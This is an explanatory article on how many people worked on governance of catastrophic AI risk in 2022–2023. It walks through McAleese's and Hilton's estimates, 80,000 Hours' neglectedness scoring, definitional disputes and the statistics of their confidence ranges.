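# How Many People Worked on AI Catastrophic-Risk Governance in 2022–2023

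## What was counted and why

In 2022 about 100 people, measured in full-time equivalents, worked on governance of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), out of about 400 who worked directly on existential risk from AI. Both numbers are estimates. Stephen McAleese and Benjamin Hilton did most of the counting. McAleese listed organisations and added up the relevant staff at each. Hilton, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, combined three estimates, one of which drew on McAleese's. Both arrived at roughly 100 for governance, and the ranges they worked with run from about 40 to more than 300.

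### What the terms cover

AI governance is work on the policies, institutions and company practices that shape how AI is developed and used. In its career review of the field, 80,000 Hours expected national governments and the companies developing AI to matter most. It sorted the work into six kinds: government posts, research on policy and strategy, jobs inside AI companies, advocacy and lobbying, third-party auditing and evaluation, and international coordination. 80,000 Hours knew of few openings in advocacy or auditing, even after public interest in AI rose in 2023.

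A member of the policy team at an AI company, for example, works out how a new model might cause serious harm, drafts internal rules to prevent it (such as requiring outside testers to search the model for dangerous behaviour before release) and persuades colleagues to adopt them. A technical AI safety researcher at the same company works on the model itself, trying to make it behave as its users intend. Hilton and McAleese both put these two people in separate categories.

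Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale. Existential risk is a narrower term, which Hilton (2022), in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, used for human extinction or an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* contrasts a hypothetical nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everyone and so prevents all later generations from existing. Only the second is existential. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, include any risk from AI that is morally comparable to extinction or worse. Hilton and McAleese both counted work on existential risk, so their totals exclude, at least in principle, a policy analyst whose only concern is a large but recoverable disaster.

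A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working time. Two people who each spend half their working week on the problem count as one FTE, so 100 FTE may mean more than 100 people.

The counts also come with confidence intervals, which here are ranges that the estimator thinks contain the true number with a stated probability. Hilton gave his estimate of 400 a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. He had no random sample from which to compute this range, as a pollster would, so its width largely reflects his judgement of how wrong the staff lists, and his own decisions about them, might be. The interval is lopsided because he treated errors as multiplicative, with the lower end at half the central figure and the upper end at two and a half times it.

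### Why anyone counted

80,000 Hours advises people on which problems to work on in their careers. It compares problems by scale, solvability and neglectedness, which depends on how much money or labour already goes to a problem. Assessing neglectedness calls for a headcount. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* bases the case for considering neglectedness on diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so a newcomer to a crowded field finds less of value left to do. For example, mass immunisation of children does a great deal of good, but governments and major foundations already pursue it vigorously, so a further donor may achieve more elsewhere.

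80,000 Hours thinks that returns most likely diminish logarithmically. On that assumption, growth from 100 workers to 200 achieves as much as growth from 1,000 to 2,000, and the value of one more worker falls in proportion to the number already there. Its scoring table has the same shape. A problem with one full-time worker scores 12, and every tenfold increase in staff takes off two points. For N workers, then:

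score = 12 − 2 log₁₀ N

The published table has rows only for powers of ten. The formula supplies the values in between.

| Full-time staff | Score | What the number represents |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8.8 | Low end of the governance ranges |
| 100 | 8.0 | Central estimate for governance |
| 300 | 7.0 | Hilton's first total for all work on existential risk from AI |
| 400 | 6.8 | His revised total |
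| 1,000 | 6.0 | Top of his 90% interval |
| 1 million | 0 | Lowest score in the table |

Raising the count from 300 to 400 lowers the score by about a quarter of a point, which helps explain why the most widely used count was made quickly. In *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, Hilton (2023) says he spent about two days on it, after spending three or four hours on the earlier estimate of 300. He expected further work not to change anyone's decision, since the field is highly neglected at either figure.

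The uncertainty matters more for governance alone. The value of one more worker changes by a factor of seven and a half depending on whether the field has 40 workers or 300. This matters a good deal when comparing governance with technical safety research, since their central estimates of 100 and 300 workers differ only by a factor of three, but it hardly matters when comparing AI governance with global health.

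The framework also has a column for spending, which provides a rough check on the headcount. When the columns give different scores, 80,000 Hours uses the lower one. Hilton estimated that around $50 million was spent on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, which gives a score of 6.6, close to the 6.8 for 400 people. The two figures are two years apart, so the match is weak evidence.

Gaps between fields are far larger than any of these uncertainties. 80,000 Hours compared about $300 billion of annual spending on global health with less than $100 million on factory farming. Its more recent guide to the world's most pressing problems puts annual philanthropic spending at $6–10 billion on climate change and $1 billion on pandemic prevention. The guide also compares the millions of people who work on climate change or global health with about 1,000 who research AI control and alignment,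 the technical problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. Under the formula, adding one worker to a problem with 400 people counts for 2,500 times as much as adding one to a problem with a million, before accounting for scale or solvability.

Hilton also compared his $50 million with the billions spent on making AI more capable. A condensed version of his profile, *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile*, gives the ratio as about 1,000 to one. It mistakenly describes all 400 people as researchers working directly on alignment, though Hilton's total included about 100 people working on governance and advocacy.

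The neglectedness argument has conditions, several of which 80,000 Hours states itself. A shortage of workers is a good sign only if others neglect the problem for bad reasons, and returns to additional work may increase for a while in a very small field. A narrowly defined problem also tends to look more pressing than a broad one, as malaria does compared with global health in general. Counting only direct work on existential risk can have the same effect. The comparison is fair only if the estimate of scale uses the same definition and the useful side effects of other people's work are counted elsewhere. 80,000 Hours counts them under solvability, because doubling the direct effort will solve less of the remaining problem when much of the progress comes from neighbouring fields.

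There is also a case for counting governance separately. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* disputes 80,000 Hours' definition of neglectedness because an approach may have almost nobody working on it even when the problem as a whole is well staffed. A single total of 400 would conceal such a difference between technical research and policy. Splitting the total automatically raises the score of each part, so anyone who scores governance at 8.0 should also consider how much of the risk governance alone could remove.

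One commenter on Hilton's 2023 post argued that emphasizing how few people work "directly" on existential risk encourages an us-versus-them attitude and discounts researchers whose work is technically indistinguishable from that of the people counted. Concern about the risk was already spreading among AI researchers, and a small, official-looking number might make the newcomers feel that they did not belong. The objection is mainly about how people use the figure, but it also bears on accuracy. If counted and uncounted researchers do work that looks the same, the distinction between them depends on motive, which a staff list does not record.

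### The sequence of counts

In his August 2022 profile of AI risk, Hilton estimated that around 300 people were working on the problem, with a 90% interval of roughly 100 to 1,500, and that about two thirds of them were in technical research. The number surprised some readers. One asked how so few people could be working on a problem that had been near the top of the agenda for most of a decade in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Hilton answered that he was using a strict definition, that the field had barely existed ten years earlier, and that it had few senior people to train newcomers.

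In September 2022, McAleese counted about 300 technical and 100 non-technical researchers, using "non-technical" to mean governance, policy, strategy and related work. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. On 19 December, 80,000 Hours raised its figure from 300 to 400. In a separate post in January 2023, Hilton said the change reflected an improved estimate, not a notable rise in the number of researchers.

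The governance figure stayed at 100 in that revision, because Hilton first placed a third of 300 people outside technical research and later a quarter of 400. The whole increase was in technical research, which went from about 200 people to about 300. His interval for the total also narrowed, from 100–1,500 to 200–1,000. The geometric midpoint of the older interval is about 390, so the new central figure of 400 was well within what he had already thought likely.

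ChatGPT and the chatbots that followed it brought wide attention to AI, and 80,000 Hours dates the growth of interest in regulating AI to late 2022 and 2023. Most of the people Hilton and McAleese counted already held their posts before then, so the figure of 100 is best read as the size of the field just before this growth. The current text of the 80,000 Hours profile, retitled *Loss of control*, likewise gives the 400 as an estimate for 2022 and adds that the number has probably grown.

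### Earlier guesses

Before making his own count, McAleese collected existing figures. The lowest, from a Vox article, was about 50 people working full-time on technical AI safety in 2020. A presentation gave a figure of fewer than 100 people in technical alignment in 2021. Two forum posts from 2022 gave 100–200 and about 150, again for technical work only. Hilton's original estimate of 300 covered all work on existential risk from AI. The highest figure was for the effective altruism movement, where 450 of the roughly 2,000 highly engaged members in 2021 were working on AI safety, though McAleese did not record whether they did so full-time.

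Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had offered another guess on Twitter in 2022. He estimated that there were about ten AI safety groups with about ten researchers each, or 100 researchers in all, up from some 30 in 2017. Responding later to McAleese's count, he said that his guess had been off the top of his head and had missed the last year of growth. By then he had raised his estimate to 300 technical researchers, which he thought was more likely too high than too low.

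The guesses cannot support the conclusion that the field grew sixfold in two years, even though they rise from 50 to 300 if the 450 is excluded. The 50 covers only technical researchers, while the 300 includes strategy, policy and advocacy. Todd's revision also shows how much one person's estimate could change when he took more care over it.

Of the figures McAleese gathered, only Hilton's estimate of 300 people gave a separate number for policy and strategy work. That number, 100, reappears in the later estimates. In his own count, McAleese also put more effort into the technical side. He considered his non-technical figure less accurate because technical research is more clearly defined.

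## Deciding who counts

A researcher who works full-time on treaties to prevent human extinction from AI belongs in any count of the field, but few governance jobs are so easy to classify. A think-tank analyst may write about facial recognition one month and dangerous AI models the next, and a civil servant may deal with both in one morning. Hilton and McAleese had to decide how much of this mixed work to include, and that decision can change the figure for a single organisation by a factor of five.

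### Hilton's rules

In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, the version of his January post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hilton (2023) included researchers, engineers and other staff who seemed to work directly on technical AI safety or on AI strategy and governance. He excluded people still building skills for a career in the field. He counted only time spent on potentially existential risks, so an analyst who spent two days of a five-day week on them would add 0.4 FTE.

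Hilton had to judge from outside what people "seemed" to do. For his first estimate, he went through the organisations in AI Watch, a public database of people and groups in AI safety, and guessed what share of the listed employees worked directly on existential risk. He considered, for example, whether a group's research agenda seemed to be specifically about AI safety. He later specified that engineers don't count if the AI systems they build could be used for safety research but have another main purpose.

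In September 2022 Hilton explained his strict definition to readers of the problem profile. He did not count his own time writing the profile, or anyone else at 80,000 Hours, although he thought people outside direct work did a lot that was relevant. He was unsure whether to count the operations team of an AI safety organisation. He generally thought such ambiguities mattered much less than the errors in the data. That is plausible for an operations team of two or three people, but less so for the choice of which risks to include.

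Hilton's 90% interval partly allows for this, because he wanted a number that would be "truthful, across a distribution of plausible definitions". Someone who uses a slightly different definition may therefore get a different total without contradicting him.

McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, drew nearly the same outer boundary, excluding problems such as biased algorithms and the safety of self-driving cars. He used "researcher" for anyone who worked within that boundary. His non-technical category also included "meta-level work", with his own post as the example, so he would have counted hours like those Hilton spent on the profile, which Hilton left out.

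### Existential risk or wider harm

Counting only people who worked on existential risk matches the headcount to the problem that 80,000 Hours was scoring. It also excludes the much larger number of people who worked on privacy, discrimination and copyright. If they were included, a change of 50 people in the smaller field would be too small to notice.

The case for a wider count is that governance measures rarely separate one harm from another. A law that makes companies test their models before release and report serious accidents might cover both a system that discriminates against job applicants and one that could help someone build a biological weapon. The same official might enforce it in both cases.

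Widening the definition raises the total, probably by more than any other choice. For example, 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* cites an estimate of 1,100 people for 2025, but says this may be an undercount because it includes only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety. 80,000 Hours guesses that a few thousand people work on major risks from AI, though not all of them on power-seeking AI. The same profile says the 2022 estimate of 300 was for "catastrophic" risks, a broader term than "existential", which the original text used.

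The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at the University of Cambridge, illustrates the problem because its staff study AI from many sides. McAleese first estimated, with low confidence, that it had 10 full-time non-technical researchers, with a range of 5 to 70. A commenter, Mauricio, replied that Leverhulme and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also at Cambridge, together had at most a few such researchers focused on AI safety. McAleese cut his Leverhulme estimate to 5. Mauricio then pointed out that the relevant page of its website listed only five people, including one already counted at the other centre and another who did not seem to focus on safety. McAleese had found 7 senior research fellows and 14 research fellows, many of whom also worked at other organisations. He settled on 4, with a range of 3 to 10, less than two days after Mauricio's first comment.

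Three years later, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) put Leverhulme's count at 25. A Leverhulme staff member, who posts as sean o h, replied that the 25 covered a very broad range of work on governance, ethics and the humanities. He thought maybe a quarter of it was specifically relevant to governing transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society). McAleese answered that he had guessed the relevant fraction at each organisation, might have guessed too high in some cases, and could lower Leverhulme's.

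A quarter of 25 is about 6, so by the staff member's estimate, Leverhulme's work on the problem had grown from 4 to about 6. Anyone comparing only the published figures would conclude that it had grown sixfold, from 4 to 25. Even 6 may be too many for governance, because he included a group that mainly does technical evaluation of AI systems and advises policymakers on the results. His estimate of a quarter is a rough guess with a question mark after it, but he knew the people, while McAleese was working from websites.

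The choice also affects the total. McAleese's final non-technical figure for 2022 was 86. Counting all 21 Leverhulme fellows instead of 4 would have raised it to 103, an increase of about a fifth from one organisation.

A similar dispute arose over the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington. Mauricio had heard that well under ten of its researchers focused on safety. McAleese thought it had a core group of about 5, with another 20 to 30 people around it. He kept his figure at 10, partly because CSET had already published more than 20 works that year, though only about half seemed to concern AI governance. The number of publications is a weak reason to raise a headcount, since a productive researcher still counts as one FTE.

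### Krueger's objection

David Krueger, an academic whose research group McAleese had counted on the technical side, objected to drawing this boundary. In his comment on Hilton's 2023 post, he warned of an us-versus-them attitude towards researchers doing much the same work. He also argued that the people inside the boundary do not know which approaches reduce the risk most and have reached little consensus. He suspected that the consensus they do have is partly due to their community's insularity. If he is right, the boundary is a poor guide to whose work helps. He wanted people to work out which research is most useful for existential safety, seek agreement on it outside the existing community, and encourage more researchers to aim at it explicitly.

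Hilton's rule depends on what people work on, whatever they call themselves, but the two are hard to separate in practice. Hilton said in 2022 that effective altruists had probably started most of the organisations founded for AI safety, and that his focus on existential risk made it even more likely that he was looking at a strict subset of that movement. He meant this to explain why the number was small, but it also supports Krueger's point about an in-group.

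Hilton's reason for leaving out indirect work changed. In September 2022 he said there were reasons to think much of the work on lesser harms from AI was not very relevant to existential risk. He contrasted it with biology, where a good deal of policy work applies both to major pandemics and to pandemics that could end humanity. By January 2023 he accepted that a lot of wider work on AI safety and ethics did seem relevant, but he still excluded it and referred readers to 80,000 Hours' problem framework, which accounts for such work under solvability.

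The later reason is better because the contribution of Krueger's uncounted researchers appears elsewhere in the assessment, so nobody has to believe that they achieve nothing. But it works only for readers who use the whole framework. Quoting the 400 alone, or the 100 for governance, gives the impression that nobody else's work helps. Krueger had technical research in mind, and the overlap is probably greater in governance, where a single law can address both kinds of harm.

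### Research, advocacy and government

Clarke (2022), in *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, arranged governance work along a spectrum from foundational to applied. At the foundational end, researchers look for good high-level goals and plans to reach them. Further along, people turn the research into concrete policies and advocate for them, and at the applied end civil servants and others implement them. Clarke treated field-building separately because it aims to help indirectly, by creating a community of people who work on the problem.

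One case from 2022 covers most of this spectrum. A commenter on Hilton's profile, posting as weeatquince, described work to influence the voluntary guidance that the US government was then writing for AI companies. The goal was a recommendation that companies use a sandbox, an environment cut off from the outside world, to test systems that could improve themselves and would be dangerous if they went wrong. A research-only count would include the person who worked out why sandboxing helps but leave out the advocate who argued for it in Washington and the official who wrote it into the guidance.

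The practical argument for counting only researchers is that they publish under their own names, which makes them easier to find than advocates or officials. There was also an argument of principle in Hilton's profile, which said that the field did not yet know which policies would be useful to implement. That would make advocacy premature. The same commenter disagreed, saying that governments were already making AI policy, that some options were clearly better than others in some cases, and that a database of more than 250 policy proposals on existential risk already existed. Definitions of the field mostly support counting more than researchers. The researcher Matthijs Maas's definition, which *A summary of current work in AI governance* adopts, covers the "study and shaping" of the institutions that affect AI.

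In January 2022, Clarke guessed that about 60 AI governance researchers were motivated by concern for AI's very long-term impact. McAleese's figure that autumn was 86. Some of the difference may be growth, but Clarke's figure also included only researchers with that motive. A commenter on his overview noted that very few people at CSET had that motive, and that more did at OpenAI and DeepMind, though not a majority.

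Hilton explicitly included advocacy in the non-technical quarter of his estimate of 400 people. McAleese also included it, but less explicitly. Mauricio objected that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI and other technologies, had no research section on its website and listed about two researchers on its team page. McAleese counted five people there who worked on AI policy and governance, and settled on an estimate of four. Restricting the field to research would roughly halve that estimate. For 2025, McAleese put advocacy groups in a separate category, which accounts for 79 of the 489 FTE in his governance table.

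The omission of civil servants and legislative staff is more serious, because 80,000 Hours expected governments to be among the places that mattered most. McAleese's 2022 table lists no government bodies. He used staff pages, publications and LinkedIn, and looked for people outside his listed organisations through Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance". A parliamentary aide who drafts amendments has little reason to keep such a profile. Hilton's rules would count the aide, at least for the time spent on relevant work, but he too relied on lists of organisations known for work on AI risk.

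Leaving officials out makes sense because most of them deal with AI alongside other duties, their employers do not publish how they spend their time, and the share spent on existential risk is usually small. But if 200 officials worldwide each gave one day a week to the problem, they would contribute 40 FTE and raise McAleese's 86 by almost half. The figure of 200 is illustrative, since neither Hilton nor McAleese estimated the true number.

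By 2025 governments had set up specialised agencies, which are much easier to count. McAleese put the European AI Office at 50 FTE, the governance side of the UK's AI Security Institute at 25, and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at 10. None of the three existed when he made his first count. Together they make up 85 of his total of 489, and a comparison with 2022 should separate them from growth at research groups.

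### Company policy teams

AI companies decide which models to build and release, so a policy team that changes those decisions may do more than an outside institute of the same size. That team also deals with copyright, competition law and the company's public image, and part of its job may be to resist regulation. Outsiders can rarely tell how the team divides its time.

McAleese included such teams. He raised his estimate for OpenAI from 5 to 10 after another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, said it had more than five people in non-technical work, and his final estimate for DeepMind was also 10. He had low confidence in both figures and gave each a range of 1 to 20. His total of 86 would fall to 66 without the two companies and rise to 106 with both at the top of their ranges. A later commenter doubted that OpenAI had ten people working only on long-term risks.

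Counts can also be inconsistent about which AI companies they include. The governance table in McAleese's 2025 list has 10 FTE each for OpenAI and DeepMind but no entry for Anthropic or xAI. The Leverhulme staff member who commented on the list could see a case for including all the leading AI companies or none of them, but not just some. McAleese agreed to add more companies.

### Support staff, part-timers and trainees

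Research groups would produce less without operations managers, recruiters and fundraisers. But these staff do not make or research AI policy, and counting them would make an organisation appear to do more governance work whenever it hired more administrators. Including them would greatly increase the overall total, since Hilton put complementary roles at around 800, twice the number in direct work.

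The line is hard to apply at a small organisation. Stein-Perlman told McAleese that AI Impacts, a research group, had exactly five people in non-technical work. McAleese found two researchers and two support staff on its website and used an estimate of 3, which matched neither the number of researchers nor the total. He was stricter with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and its Stanford counterpart, which together accounted for 15 people on his first list. He removed both when he could find no full-time researchers at either.

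Part-time work is simpler to count in principle, because full-time equivalents (FTE) include it without treating every part-time worker as full-time. McAleese counted a part-time employee as roughly half a full-time one. Even so, estimates for Epoch, a small institute that studies trends in AI, ranged from his original 10 to the 3 FTE that Mauricio had heard of. Stein-Perlman thought it had at least 5, and McAleese chose 4.

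The allowance for part-timers covers only people at the listed organisations. An academic commenting on the McAleese count of 2025 argued that many people work on AI safety at institutions that do not use the label. McAleese agreed, citing a researcher who splits their time between ordinary tests of language models and new methods for making them safe. His count would miss that person completely, but would include a half-time post at a listed institute as half an FTE.

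Affiliations, by contrast, lead to overcounting. AI Watch lists the psychologist Alison Gopnik under the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre. Anyone adding up names by organisation would count her three times, even if AI risk took up only a small part of her year.

Hilton's exclusion of people still in training is easy to defend when they are only taking courses, because including them would measure the future size of the field. The rule is harder to apply to a doctoral student who publishes policy papers, or to a think-tank fellow who drafts legislation as part of the fellowship. McAleese included some trainees in his technical count. His residual category of 80 people covered master's and doctoral students as well as participants in SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers and had about 31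 fellows that summer. Hilton later used McAleese's figures as one of his three inputs, with only minor changes to the categories, so his estimate probably includes some trainees his own rule excluded. The effect on the governance count is small, because McAleese's residual category for governance had only 10 people.

### The corporate meaning of AI governance

In business, "AI governance" usually means the internal rules and checks that keep an organisation's use of AI lawful and in line with its aims. The people who do this form a separate and much larger profession. Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. The report draws on a spring 2024 IAPP survey of more than 670 respondents from 45 countries and territories, and on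 case studies of seven companies.

In the survey, 77% of organisations were working on AI governance, including 30% of those that did not yet use AI. The privacy team and the legal and compliance team most often had primary responsibility (22% each), followed by IT (17%). Typical tasks included adding questions about AI to existing privacy assessments and preparing for the European Union's AI Act. Only 10 of 671 respondents said they would need no more AI governance staff in the following twelve months.

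An estimate of 100 people for the whole world looks far too low next to these figures. If every respondent came from a different organisation, more than 500 organisations in the sample alone were doing AI governance in the corporate sense. The survey probably over-represents organisations with an established compliance function, so the 77% does not apply to companies in general. Even at a fraction of that rate, though, the profession would be far larger than Hilton's field.

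The two populations overlap a little. A compliance officer at a bank who checks that a loan-scoring model meets the AI Act is outside the 2022 counts under any of the definitions above. But a compliance officer at a company that develops advanced AI might spend half the week deciding which dangerous capabilities to test for before a release, and would count as half an FTE under Hilton's third rule.

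## Counting staff organisation by organisation

McAleese reached his figure of 100 by listing organisations, estimating the staff at each, and adding up the results, a method he called an organisational estimate. Readers can check such a count one organisation at a time, and several did so within two days.

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* ranks web pages listing an organisation's researchers as its most reliable source, followed by answers from people who worked there, then publications and posts, and finally LinkedIn's employee counts. For governance, insiders' answers may deserve to come first, because a staff page shows who works at an institute but seldom how much of their time goes to existential risk. At an institute that also works on other topics, such as Leverhulme, that share matters more than the number of names.

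McAleese used software to collect publication data from websites, then counted the distinct authors. For DeepMind he used papers tagged as safety research, and he sorted OpenAI's papers by hand. On the Alignment Forum, a website for technical research on making AI safe, he counted everyone who had posted. Author counts include many occasional contributors. By fitting a curve to six months of Alignment Forum posts, McAleese estimated that about 80 authors had one post, 16 had two and 6 had three. Counting authors also works better for technical research than for governance, because a company's policy staff spend much of their time on internal rules and briefings that never appear in a list of papers.

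### The 2022 table

McAleese's final list of non-technical organisations has 13 rows, including the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute; Rethink Priorities, a think tank; and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. The bounds are those of what he called 95% confidence intervals. The second column shows how confident he was in each row, given the information he had.

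| Organisation | Confidence | Lower bound | Estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Medium | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| Epoch | High | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | High | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Medium | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| OpenAI | Low | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| DeepMind | Low | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Medium | 2 | 3 | 7 |
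| Future of Life Institute | Medium | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | High | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Open Philanthropy | Medium | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| AI Impacts | High | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Rethink Priorities | High | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Other | Low | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| **Total** | Medium | **41** | **86** | **203** |

McAleese rounded 86 up to 100, and 277 technical researchers up to 300. The 14 people added to the first figure outnumber the staff in any single row. He warned that he had probably missed some organisations and that the true figures could be higher, which partly justifies rounding up.

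Five rows have an estimate of exactly 10, which add up to 50 of the 86 people. These estimates look more like round guesses than headcounts. For the "Other" row, McAleese found about 8 people through Google Scholar who did not work at the listed organisations, and he entered 10.

The rows in which he had low confidence (OpenAI, DeepMind and "Other") account for 30 of the 86 people in the governance count, or 35%. On the technical side, he had low confidence only in the Anthropic row, which accounts for 15 of the 277 researchers, or about 5%. This supports his view that the technical figure was more accurate. But the governance estimate has a slightly narrower range in relative terms. Its upper bound is about five times the lower, compared with 5.6 times for technical research.

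### From 93 to 86

McAleese had already corrected this table several times. When Mauricio commented, a few hours after the post appeared, the non-technical total stood at 93, and he argued for about 55. He first cut the total to about 42, mainly because he thought that several of the organisations had few or no researchers focused on safety. He then added 13 people from two organisations missing from the list. Eight were the AI governance team at Rethink Priorities, a figure that another commenter, Peter Wildeford, had reported, and five were Mauricio's guess for Open Philanthropy.

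For some organisations, Mauricio wrote only that they had "a few" relevant people. Counting "a few" as three gives a total of 56, within one of the total he gave. The table below makes the same assumption and compares his figures with McAleese's.

| Organisation | McAleese's total of 93 | Mauricio's correction | McAleese's final table |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | 10 | 0 | Removed |
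| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | 5 | 0 | Removed |
| GoodAI | 10 | 3 | Moved to technical list |
| Epoch | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Leverhulme and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 15 | 3 | 7 |
| Future of Life Institute | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| OpenAI and DeepMind | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Rethink Priorities | Not listed | 8 | 8 |
| Open Philanthropy | Not listed | 5 | 5 |
| Other | Not listed | Not included | 10 |
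| GovAI, Center on Long-Term Risk and AI Impacts | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| **Total** | **93** | **56** | **86** |

McAleese first replied that Mauricio's estimate seemed more accurate than his own. Over the next few days he accepted most of the cuts, which removed 40 people, but he also added 33, so the total fell by only 7. Ten of the 40 were researchers at GoodAI, an AI company, whom he moved to the technical list because their work seemed more technical than he had assumed.

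The final total stayed well above 55 mainly because it included people Mauricio's sum had not. McAleese doubled his estimates for OpenAI and DeepMind and added the "Other" row. Together, these changes account for 20 of the 30-person difference between 56 and 86, and CSET accounts for another 7.

The evidence for those 20 additions was thin. Stein-Perlman's report of more than five people at OpenAI could mean as few as six, and McAleese made the same change for DeepMind without explaining it. Mauricio thought the "Other" row should be about 4. The final table would total about 67 if his figures replaced McAleese's for CSET, Epoch, the two Cambridge centres, the Future of Life Institute and "Other". By the end of the exchange, the disagreement had narrowed from 55 versus 93 to roughly 67 versus 86.

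### The CSET row

CSET was the largest organisation whose figure McAleese refused to change. Mauricio thought that only a few of its researchers belonged in the count. McAleese's description of a core group of about five, with 20 to 30 people around it, can be made to fit his estimate. If the core group worked full-time on existential risk and 25 others gave it a fifth of their time, CSET would contribute exactly 10 FTE:

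5 + (25 × 0.2) = 10

That would make the estimate defensible, but neither man offered evidence about how the wider group divided its time.

If CSET had only three relevant researchers, the total would fall from 86 to 79. If all 35 people in McAleese's upper description counted in full, it would rise to 111. His range of 5 to 40 includes 35 but not 3. The lower bound assumes that at least the whole core group belonged in the count, which was the point in dispute.

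### How wide the range should be

McAleese added up the lower bounds for each organisation to get 41 and the upper bounds to get 203. By his own estimates, each organisation had only about one chance in forty of exceeding its upper bound. For the total to reach 203, he would have to have underestimated nearly every organisation by about as much as he thought possible, which is unlikely unless all the estimates share a common source of error.

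If the errors were independent, an overestimate at one organisation would often cancel an underestimate at another. The usual way to combine independent errors is to take the distance from each estimate to its bound, square the distances, add them and take the square root of the sum. In the order of the 13 rows, the distances down to the lower bounds give:

√(5² + 2² + 5² + 1² + 9² + 9² + 1² + 1² + 0² + 3² + 1² + 3² + 5²) = √263 ≈ 16

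The distances up to the upper bounds give:

√(30² + 6² + 5² + 6² + 10² + 10² + 4² + 2² + 5² + 10² + 7² + 2² + 20²) = √1,795 ≈ 42

The range is 86 − 16 = 70 to 86 + 42 = 128, or roughly 70 to 130, which is just over a third as wide as McAleese's. CSET alone contributes 900 of the 1,795 in the upward sum, and OpenAI and DeepMind together contribute 162 of the 263 in the downward sum. Better information about these three organisations would narrow the range more than better information about all the other rows combined.

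Most rows have more room above the estimate than below it. The upward distances add up to 117 and the downward ones to 45. This affects the centre of the range as well as its width. Suppose that each true figure is equally likely to lie above or below McAleese's estimate, and that the errors on each side follow half of a normal curve. The average error on each side is then about 0.41 times the distance to the bound, and the expected total is:

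86 + ½ × 0.41 × (117 − 45) ≈ 101

McAleese did not make this calculation, and it assumes his bounds are correct. But it uses his table and gives some support to his round figure of 100.

Assuming independent errors is too optimistic, though. One person made all 13 judgements, using the same definition and similar kinds of source. If he was too generous about what counted as work on existential risk, he probably overestimated staff numbers at CSET, Leverhulme and the company policy teams alike. The corrections suggest that this happened. McAleese recorded his original bounds for four of the estimates he later lowered: Epoch, Leverhulme, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. Each had a lower bound of 5 and a final estimate of 3 or 4. Four final estimates below their original 95% ranges would be very unlikely if the errors were independent and the bounds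 were sound. However, Mauricio picked out rows that looked too high, so these four exaggerate the problem.

Assuming that the errors in different organisations' counts are completely dependent is too pessimistic, because an out-of-date staff page at AI Impacts does not affect the count for DeepMind's policy team. The corrections also removed 40 people and added 33, so most of the change cancelled out.

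The correlation between errors measures how far they move together, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are completely shared. With the same correlation r between every pair of rows, the distance from 86 to either end of the range is:

√[(1 − r) × (sum of the squared distances) + r × (sum of the distances)²]

| Correlation between errors | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 128 |
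| 0.25 | 59 | 155 |
| 0.5 | 52 | 174 |
| 1 | 41 | 203 |

Nobody has measured the correlation between the errors, but even a modest one widens the range considerably. Putting Mauricio's numbers into the final table gives about 67, which is just outside the range for independent errors and well inside the range for a correlation of 0.25. His main complaint was that McAleese's estimates were too high for several organisations at once, and the calculation with independent errors assumes this doesn't happen.

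These ranges are also limited because an organisation that McAleese failed to list has no row and therefore no upper bound. The "Other" row covers some of the people he missed, but it relies on his guess at how many there were.

### Errors that raise or lower the count

**Double counting** raises the total. Thomas Kwa, a commenter, found that four or five of the leading Alignment Forum authors of 2022 already worked at organisations on McAleese's lists. McAleese then went through about six months of authors by hand and replaced his earlier figure with a residual group of about 80 people. The same problem arises in governance when academics hold posts at several institutes, as many of Leverhulme's fellows did. An organisation can also be listed twice. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gave Apart Research two rows in its technical table, with 10 and 40 FTE, which McAleese confirmed was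 a mistake after a reader noticed it.

**Treating affiliates as staff** also raises the count. The AI page of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk listed many affiliates, advisers and co-founders. McAleese found three full-time researchers and four research affiliates, and settled on three. Counting all seven would have more than doubled the figure. The problem was larger at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a technical research group whose website listed 40 people, including 21 graduate students and 11 interns. One reader thought about six people there did recognisable alignment research. McAleese, who regarded graduate students and interns as full-time researchers, put the number at 25.

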